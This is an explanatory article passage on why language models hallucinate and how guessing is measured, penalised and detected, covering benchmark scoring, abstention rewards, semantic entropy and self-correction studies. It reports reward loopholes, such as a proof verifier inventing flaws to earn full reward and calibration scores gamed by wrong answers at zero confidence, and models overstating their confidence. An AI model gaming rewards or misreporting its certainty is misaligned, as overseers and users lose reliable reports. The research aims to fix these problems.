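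The results of Dubanowska and colleagues are also a reason for caution about the deception-related features that Scott Alexander says are active during hallucinations. They cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they negated the sentences. SAPLMA was tracking something closer to "true and contains no negation" than to truth. A feature labelled "deception" could likewise respond to something else, such as fiction or guesswork.

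### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers can accidentally teach a model to guess when they fine-tune it, which means training it further on example questions and answers. Suppose one example gives the birthday of someone who never appeared in the pretraining text. The developers intend the example to teach the model that date, but it also trains the model to give a date when it has no information about the person.

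In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts by whether a model could already answer questions about them, then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned the unknown facts, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. Stopping the training early prevented many of these mistakes, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones.

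Kang, Wallace and colleagues found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that when a fine-tuned model receives an unfamiliar question, its answer tends to resemble the answers that developers gave to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. If those answers were specific dates and names, the model makes up dates and names. Developers can make the model more likely to abstain on other unfamiliar questions by replacing those answers with "I don't know".

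This requires developers to know which facts their model has learned. The right label for an example differs between models because a fact that one learned in pretraining may be missing from another.

### Why guessing wins under accuracy

Teaching a model to abstain may lower its test scores. Most tests measure accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Even a wild guess is therefore better than a blank, as in Scott Alexander's exam. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, because whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, some response has a chance of being correct.

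On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%, because it declined to answer most of the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined give essentially no credit for saying "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user is supposed to get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6. Language models used as graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

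These scores clearly reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers effectively optimise such scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. But Kalai and colleagues don't compare models developed under different scoring rules, so it remains unknown how much of the hallucination in current chatbots the scores cause.

### Penalties and confidence thresholds

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

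p − (1 − p)·L

This is above zero only if p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold t is 75%. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, its expected score is −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

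Examiners can create the same incentive by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, answering raises the model's expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an abbreviation. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question. When it is unsure, a model can then guess if wrong answers carry no penalty, or say it does not know if the penalty is high.

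When the two OpenAI models were told that only correct answers counted and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower under ordinary conditions because it often abstained, not because it knew less.

### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a safeguard against hallucination. They used their two-answer check, in which a model abstains if its answers disagree, and scored four leading models on SimpleQA with and without a stated rule.

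In each cell of the table, the score without the check comes first and the score with it second.

| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

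With no rule stated, a developer who wanted to rank high would leave the check out, because it lowered every model's accuracy. But it also cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, while right answers fell by 7 percentage points. Claude's wrong answers fell by about 10 points and its right answers by 3.

When the researchers stated the rule, the check improved all the scores, including those with penalties of 3 and 9. But they used a different procedure for the column with a stated rule and no penalty. Abstaining has no benefit when mistakes aren't penalized, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column show that a second attempt helps a little, but they aren't evidence about abstention.

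The check raised all four scores even when Kalai and colleagues deducted a point for each wrong answer without telling the models. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling the models about the penalty made them answer more cautiously even without the check. GPT-5's unchecked score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. They responded to the stated penalty for a mistake, but they overestimated how often they were right.

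Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, so a model could do well on tests with open rubrics and still guess in ordinary conversations. The scoring also has no category for an answer such as "I would guess 1987", which can be more useful than a flat claim or a refusal.

### Training with rewards for abstention and confidence

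Developers can also build a penalty for wrong answers into reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B this way in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. For a threshold τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong answer earned −τ and an abstention earned 0. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer therefore earned 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − τ, so it has the same incentive as under the exam penalty.

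The untrained model, with the threshold stated in its prompt, answered 79.4% of trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection, and 42.9% of those answers were wrong. After training with the full reward, three versions of the model answered between 27.5% and 31.0% of the questions, and between 22.1% and 28.7% of their answers were wrong. The training clearly made the model more cautious. Terven and colleagues could not tell which details of the training helped, because the differences between versions varied too much from run to run.

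This kind of training may have difficulty teaching a model to abstain because it compares each response with other responses to the same question. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, three times correctly. At a threshold of 0.6, right answers earn 0.4 and wrong ones earn −0.6. At 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the threshold doesn't affect the comparison. The size of the penalty matters only if at least one of the eight responses is an abstention, so a model that never abstains gets no signal from the penalty to start.

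Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge whether each answer was right. Their baseline used the answering model's judgement of its answers, adjusted to match how often it was right. On TriviaQA, the system answered 30.9% of questions with the selector, compared with 20.2% with the baseline, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%.

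Like the probes, the selector was much less reliable on a different collection of questions. On NQ-Open, which consists of questions people had typed into Google, it still beat the baseline on average, but 43.0% of the answers it let through were wrong. With the penalties included, the system scored slightly less than it would have by never answering.

The automatic grader also made errors, because it accepted only answers that matched a list of known wordings. In a review of 150 responses, the researchers found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked as wrong. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. Still, training with this grader can penalize a model for giving a correct answer in unexpected words.

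An alternative is to have the model always answer and also state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) propose a reward for this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence, but only −0.01 at 10%.

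If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states its confidence as exactly p. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term in the formula, a model could get a perfect reward by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out the same loophole in the calibration score of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. A model that got every question wrong with 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

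Damani and colleagues report that this reward made the model's stated confidence much more accurate without making its answers less accurate, including on kinds of questions it had not trained on. Training with the ordinary reward, which counts only whether the answer is right, made its stated confidence less accurate. When confidence is accurate, an application can hide answers below its own threshold, so developers don't need to set one penalty for every user.

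### How a hallucination rate can mislead

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a test called AA-Omniscience, which measures both knowledge and the tendency to guess. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

This is the share of a model's failures in which it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. It is easy to confuse with the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

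Suppose a model has an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. It does not answer 43% of the questions correctly. It gives wrong answers to 86% of those, which is about 37% of all questions, and abstains on the remaining 6%. About 39% of the answers it gives are wrong.

A second model has an accuracy of 20% and a hallucination rate of 40%. It answers wrongly on 32% of all questions and abstains on 48%. Its hallucination rate is less than half the first model's, but about 62% of the answers it gives are wrong. A user deciding whether to trust an answer would be better off with the first model, despite its much higher hallucination rate. The rate describes how a model behaves when it doesn't have the right answer, and we also need its accuracy to know how often that happens.

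The same calculation for the SimpleQA results gives o4-mini a hallucination rate of about 97% and GPT-5-mini one of about 25%. But more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, because SimpleQA is hard and the model had learned few of the answers.

### Questions about things that don't exist

A question about an invented name has no right answer for a model to know. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 such names by recombining parts of real ones. Examples include "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only names that never appeared in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens. Then they asked models whether these things exist, what they mean, and when and where they originated. They used another language model to judge whether each response was an abstention, and counted every other response as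 a hallucination.

Six widely used open models hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether something exists and 33.4% of questions about what it means. A question about meaning implies that the thing exists, and the models often answered as if it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable commercial model in the study, treated invented technical terms as real 2.8% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 35.0% when asked what they meant. For invented events, works and places, however, both rates were about 29%, so the phrasing of the question can't explain all of the errors.

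The names are made of familiar parts, so they may trigger the same kind of false recognition that Anthropic found with Karpathy. Jung and Gonen did not look inside the models to check this.

Larger models sometimes hallucinated more than smaller ones. When asked what invented terms meant, Meta's Llama 3 hallucinated 26.4% of the time with 8 billion weights and 50.9% with 70 billion. Specialised training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated about half as often as the general version on invented medical terms, but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated more than the general version on invented legal terms, at 89.7% compared with 63.8%.

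The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so a low rate of answering about invented names doesn't necessarily show that a model can tell real things from invented ones. Nguyen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they amplified the parts of a model that favour abstaining.

Some of the names also have more meaning than the test allows for. One is "levamisole dermatitis", a condition that does not appear in the text collection. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase might reasonably guess that it means skin inflammation caused by the drug. The guess becomes a problem if the model presents it as an established diagnosis and adds symptoms or a date of discovery.

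Jung and Gonen present the test as a stand-in for testing models on rare real concepts, which are harder to collect and check. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and name type, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare real names and at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. This supports using the test to compare how models treat unfamiliar names, but rare concepts have correct descriptions, which a model that always abstains would never give.

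An abstention can still contain a hallucination. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models had abstained, all of which the benchmark counted as successes. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about something related. Jung and Gonen checked these claims on the web and found false or invented information in 11 responses, or 17.2% of the 64.

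## Tests a model can run with nothing but itself

A model that abstains whenever a question looks hard makes few mistakes but isn't very useful. A developer therefore needs a way to tell which guesses to withhold. The tests that need the fewest resources use only additional runs of the same model, without a search engine, program or human checker.

How much a test helps depends on three numbers. Let q be the share of the model's guesses that are true. Let a be the share of true guesses that the verifier accepts, and b the share of false guesses that it accepts. (A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a guess.) The share of accepted guesses that are true is then

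qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of true guesses and 20% of false ones. If 30% of the guesses are true, 66% of the accepted ones are true. If only 5% are true, which could happen with questions about obscure people, only 19% of the accepted ones are true. In both cases the verifier also rejects 10% of the true guesses.

Passing the test multiplies the odds that a guess is true by a/b, which is 4.5 for this verifier. Odds of 3 to 7 become 13.5 to 7, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 4.5 to 19. Raising the share of true guesses from 5% to 90% among accepted guesses would require a ratio of 171, so a verifier that still accepted 90% of true guesses could accept only about one false guess in 190.

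Real tests are much weaker than that. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used on SimpleQA passed about 86% of GPT-5's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones, so a right answer was about 2.7 times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

### Agreement between samples

With more than two answers to the same question, we can measure how much they vary. Farquhar and colleagues developed a measure called semantic entropy for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their system first asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks each token. A language model, or a smaller network that judges whether one sentence implies another, then compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally, the system calculates

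H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers split into groups of six, three and one, H is about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30, and ten answers with the same meaning give 0. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would give 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. A system that withheld answers above some lower cutoff would not have printed any of them.

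Grouping answers by meaning makes entropy much better at identifying wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, whose subjects included trivia, biology and simple mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, meaning a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one about 79% of the time. Entropy calculated from the exact wording reached only 0.691, because paraphrases raise it even when the meaning stays the same. A probe trained on the models' internal activity reached 0.687. Dubanowska and colleagues found that probes failed on new kinds of questions, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training examples.

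The grouping can go wrong. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The system put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable error. A question such as "Name a river in France" would cause a similar problem, since a model could give ten different correct answers.

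Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. To test biographies written by GPT-4, the system split each text into single claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. It then had GPT-4 answer every question three more times and measured how well the answers agreed with one another and with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

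Later methods mostly change how the system compares the answers. Li and Du let an answer belong partly to several groups, which could help with cases like BSkyB, where two answers nearly agree. They also replace the entropy formula with a more general one, Rényi entropy:

H_α = ln(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

A larger α gives more weight to the most common answers, and a smaller α gives more weight to the rare ones. For the 6/3/1 split, H_α is 0.99 when α is 0.5 and 0.78 when α is 2, and it approaches the ordinary entropy of 0.90 as α approaches 1. Li and Du apply the formula to the eigenvalues of a matrix of the similarities, rather than to group sizes. They report steadier estimates than earlier methods, especially with few samples.

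*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simpler module that checks how often the words of an answer, or words very close in meaning, occur in the other samples. An answer that names a city missing from all the other samples gets a low probability. Counting words takes little computation, but it can miss contradictions, since an answer and its denial can differ by a single "not".

Agreement can also be used to choose an answer instead of rejecting one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-3.5 solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, the most common of three answers 82.5%, and the most common of nine 88.2%. When several copies of the model criticised one another's answers instead, accuracy was only 83.0% with nine responses.

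None of these methods detects an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers contain the same popular misconception, semantic entropy is 0, just as it is for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues do not count such errors as confabulation.

### Asking the model whether an answer is true

A more direct test is to show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues studied this in 2022 under the name P(True). The model doesn't have to write down a number, because researchers can read its confidence from the scores it gives to the next token. In the version that Terven and colleagues use,

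P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is the score of the token "True" minus the score of "False". If the scores are 3 and 1, d is 2 and P(True) is 0.88.

Answers with a P(True) of 0.88 may be right only 60% of the time. Terven and colleagues correct for this by replacing d with αd + β, choosing α and β to fit 500 questions with known answers. This can fix overconfidence, but as long as α is positive, it leaves the answers in the same order, so a false answer that scored higher than a true one still will. The separate selector that Terven and colleagues trained could change the order, which may be why it let through more answers with fewer mistakes.

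Asking a model to state its confidence in words is even simpler, but Terven and colleagues cite work by Xiong and others that found models often overstate it. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had base models rate their own answers from 1 to 10, and the most common rating from every model was 10.

In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, P(True) had an average AUC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy's, but it seemed to improve as models got larger. Results on more recent models are mixed. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time. When they proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

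The acceptance formula gives 87% when q = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.12, which is probably too high for a model that checks its own guesses. Davidson and colleagues made the false scores by altering the true ones, whereas a model's own wrong guess is one it already finds plausible. Their test with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, supports this concern. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

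More reasoning did not make the models much better at judging facts. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements, but reduced the bias towards accepting statements in Google's Gemini 3 models. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, usually declined to answer questions about poorly documented facts, but was less cautious when judging answers to such questions.

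### Why a proof is easier to check than a date

Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the improvement a model gets from filtering or reweighting its outputs by its own judgement of them:

gap = J(outputs after filtering) − J(outputs before filtering)

J is the average score, such as the share of correct answers. For a question with q = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the gap is 66% − 30%, or 36 percentage points. If the verifier accepts true and false answers equally often, the gap is zero.

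Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from several base models and had the same models judge them. On a set of trivia questions, Alibaba's Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights were right 14%, 29% and 41% of the time. Filtering the answers by these judgments improved the results by less than one percentage point. On small sudoku puzzles, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%.

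Someone can check a finished sudoku using only the answer and the rules, by looking for a repeated number in any row, column or block. A reader can also check a proof line by line, asking whether each step follows, without having to think of the idea that made it work. But to check a birthday such as "15 June", a model has to know the date already, and if it did, it could have given it in the first place.

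A model needs some skill to run even a simple check. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from filtering their sudoku answers, although checking a sudoku is in principle far easier than solving one. Song and colleagues suggest that these models lacked the reasoning ability to check the answers and had probably seen few examples of sudoku checking in their training data.

Self-assessment may still be useful for facts despite the trivia result. The gap compares answers to the same question, so it doesn't measure whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information. A model that can't identify the right date among its ten answers can still assign low confidence to all of them.

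A model can also recognise some facts that it can't produce. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, one of which was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. All the models learned to tell the right drug from a wrong one before they could name it. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to name the drug but could still recognise it for longer.

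One likely reason is that judging an answer is a choice between "yes" and "no", while producing it means getting a whole series of tokens right.

A model that checks its guesses by recognition could approve an outdated one when facts change. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that each question had a new answer. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify answers, they confirmed both the old and the new one. No training sentence had stated that the old answer was now wrong.

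The most recent models showed the same pattern on real facts. Davidson and colleagues compared winning lottery numbers, basketball scores and the closing prices of a major stock index from 2002 to 2024. Models could neither recall nor recognise the least documented facts. They could recognise facts with somewhat better coverage, and could both recognise and recall facts with good coverage. A model can't recognise a fact that is missing from its training data, so self-assessment helps most with facts that appear there, but too rarely for the model to recall them.

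### Asking the model to review its work

A model can look for mistakes in an answer and write a better one instead of scoring it. Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed in 2023, does this one fact at a time. The model writes a draft and then questions that would test its claims. It answers these questions separately and uses the answers to revise the draft. If the draft says that a chemist won a medal in 1931, one question might be "In which year did she win the medal?"

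The model should answer this question without seeing the draft, because otherwise it might copy the date. If it now gives 1934, it can correct the date or leave it out. The method checks whether two answers agree on each claim in a longer text. It has the same weakness, since a model that gives 1931 both times will keep that date even if it is wrong. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists the method next to semantic entropy as one of several safeguards that hospitals could combine.

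A more common approach is to ask the model to review its answer and try again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside information. Early papers reported large gains, but Huang, Chen and colleagues found that some of these gains arose because the earlier researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore never had a chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

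With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options. But a program that started at 75.8% and picked at random from the remaining options whenever it was told its answer was wrong would reach about 88% after two more guesses.

Reviewing their answers without access to the correct ones made the models less accurate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before review and after two rounds.

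| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 36.5 |

All but the GPT-3.5 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so the drops of one or two points could be due to chance, though the large drops could not. Huang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also suspect that asking a model to look for problems pushes it towards changing its answer, especially in CommonSenseQA, where many wrong options look plausible.

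Another apparent success of self-correction came from a poor first instruction. The task was to write a text that included certain concepts, and the request for a revision explained the task better than the original request did. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the full explanation in the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion from tests of four models on six sets of questions. It argues that self-correction works if the prompt doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong and if the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, is zero. These conditions may help, but they aren't enough. Huang, Chen and colleagues had tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, with a prompt that said the answer could be correct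 or incorrect. Both models still did worse after reviewing their answers.

Part of the difficulty seems to be that models treat their own text differently from a user's. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same errors in a user's message or in the model's own output. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. They were also much less likely to write words that introduce a correction after their own errors than after a user's.

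According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently correct these errors but did not do so by default. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models could recover from errors that researchers had inserted into their reasoning, even without special training in reasoning. These experiments use errors that a model can recognise. Adding "Wait" would not help a model find a fact it never learned, such as a person's birthday.

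### What happens when newer models revise

The finding from 2023 no longer holds for every task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. One task, SAT, is to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. These values can be very hard to find but are easy to check by putting them into the formula. The other questions came from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

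| Model | SAT | BBEH, open questions | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
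| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Nearly all the scores went up, but for different reasons. On SAT, Claude Haiku corrected almost three quarters of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it first got 11% of the questions right, then changed most of these to wrong answers, keeping only 2.5%. It also changed 11% of the questions from wrong to right, so the total rose slightly. That looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

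The average gain was larger on BBEH subtasks whose answers were easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. Stav and colleagues treat this figure as a rough indication because they had other language models rate how verifiable each subtask was. They also didn't compare revision with other ways of using the same amount of computation, such as taking the most common of several answers.

A model can habitually revise its answers, whether or not they contain errors. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku replaced about 99% of its first clues and scored lower as a result.

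Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models, some of them trained for reasoning, and got less favourable results. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It did so for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang's formula explains why the same model can gain on one test and lose on another:

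change in accuracy = (1 − A)·R − A·H

Revision raises accuracy only if A < R/(R + H), where A is the accuracy before revision, R is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

When Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights revised its answers on BoolQ, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right ones to wrong ones. At these rates, revision raises accuracy only for a model that starts below about 87%. Llama started at 89%, so it lost 1.1 percentage points. The same rates would have produced a gain on a harder test. The better a model is, the more careful it therefore needs to be about changing its answers.

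Revising only some answers might help. Zhang trained small programs to decide from the first answer alone whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model revised every answer and 86.0% when the program decided. In another case, always revising would have raised a model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the program prevented all of that gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the programs were always tested on questions they hadn't been trained on.

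Some of the measured changes also depend on how the experiment was set up. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 to 1,216 correct answers on GSM8K, but about half of its first attempts reached the limit on reasoning length before finishing. OLMo-3-7B's answers did not change because the system kept the first answer unless the model's output clearly indicated a change, and none of its outputs did.

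Models trained for reasoning often review their answers without being asked. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what such models write after they first reach an answer and found that over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Confirming a correct answer can be useful, but a review that confirms almost every answer rejects few false ones, so b in the acceptance formula would be nearly as large as a.

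### Models trained to grade their own proofs

A developer can also train a model to check its own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Before the training, their model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them.

Shao and colleagues began with the verifier. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs with 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier had to list the problems in a proof and give a grade. Its reward for the grade was

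1 − |its grade − the mathematicians' grade|

This left a loophole, because a verifier that gave a bad proof a 0 received the full reward even if it had made up the problems it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the problems really existed and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a verifier that invented problems no longer received the full reward. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

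Next they trained a model to write a proof and grade it in the same response. If the response had the right format, the reward was

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (quality of the self-review)

The trained verifier graded the proof. A model that writes a worthless proof scores 0.24 if it reports that the proof is worthless and explains why well, but zero if it claims the proof is perfect. A perfect proof with an honest report scores the full 1.00, so the model does best if it finds and repairs any flaws before it finishes.

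As the model improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples. Shao and colleagues produced these automatically. They ran the verifier many times on each proof, used the meta-verification step to check the problems it reported, and gave the proof the lowest grade that enough confirmed reports supported. If no report was confirmed, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human graders completely, and in spot checks its grades agreed well with experts' judgement.

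For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then used the reviews to rewrite the best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these solutions, so the results don't depend on the model's own reviews. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its attempt.

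Repeating a review can catch many more flaws if the reviews' mistakes are independent. If a single review misses a certain flaw 90% of the time, the chance that 64 independent reviews all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the model cannot detect the flaw at all, 64 reviews are no better than one. Repetition also produces more false alarms. If each review wrongly objects to a sound proof 1% of the time, and one objection is enough to reject a proof, 64 independent reviews would reject almost half of all sound proofs. That is a good reason to have a second checker examine the objections.

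Formal proof checkers, which are programs that test every step mechanically, avoid both problems but require proofs in a special language.

### When the checker has the same gaps

The most obvious objection to all these tests is that the model checking a guess has the same weights as the model that made it, or weights trained on the same text. If the training data didn't contain someone's birthday, the checker lacks that information too.

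A checker can reject a guess without having the right answer. If a model gives ten different birthdays for the same person in ten attempts, it is guessing. But this test works only when the guesses vary, and a strong pattern can make them all the same. If a model has learned that people with Raul's background code in Java, it may give that answer every time, and the agreement would make a guess look like a known fact. Agreement tests are therefore best at detecting guesses that are close to random, and worst at detecting those that the model's inductive bias strongly favours.

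The objection is weaker for proofs and puzzles. A model may lack the idea that solves a problem but still have learned the rules for checking a solution, because the same rules apply to thousands of other problems in its training data. The results on SAT and the success of DeepSeekMath-V2 support this. DeepSeekMath-V2 also shows that outside information can improve a checker before it is given a particular guess, because its verifier learned to grade from mathematicians, although it now runs without help.

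Using a different model as the checker has limited benefit because the two models can make the same errors. Davidson and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 on stock prices, which each model got right more than 90% of the time. Both models failed on the same question more than twice as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. This could be because they share training text or because some prices are harder to find anywhere. Song and colleagues found that filtering helps more when the checker is more capable and less when the generator is more capable, since a better model's errors are harder to detect. The developer of the most capable model therefore has to find the hardest errors without a stronger model to check for them.

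## Tests against search results, programs and proofs

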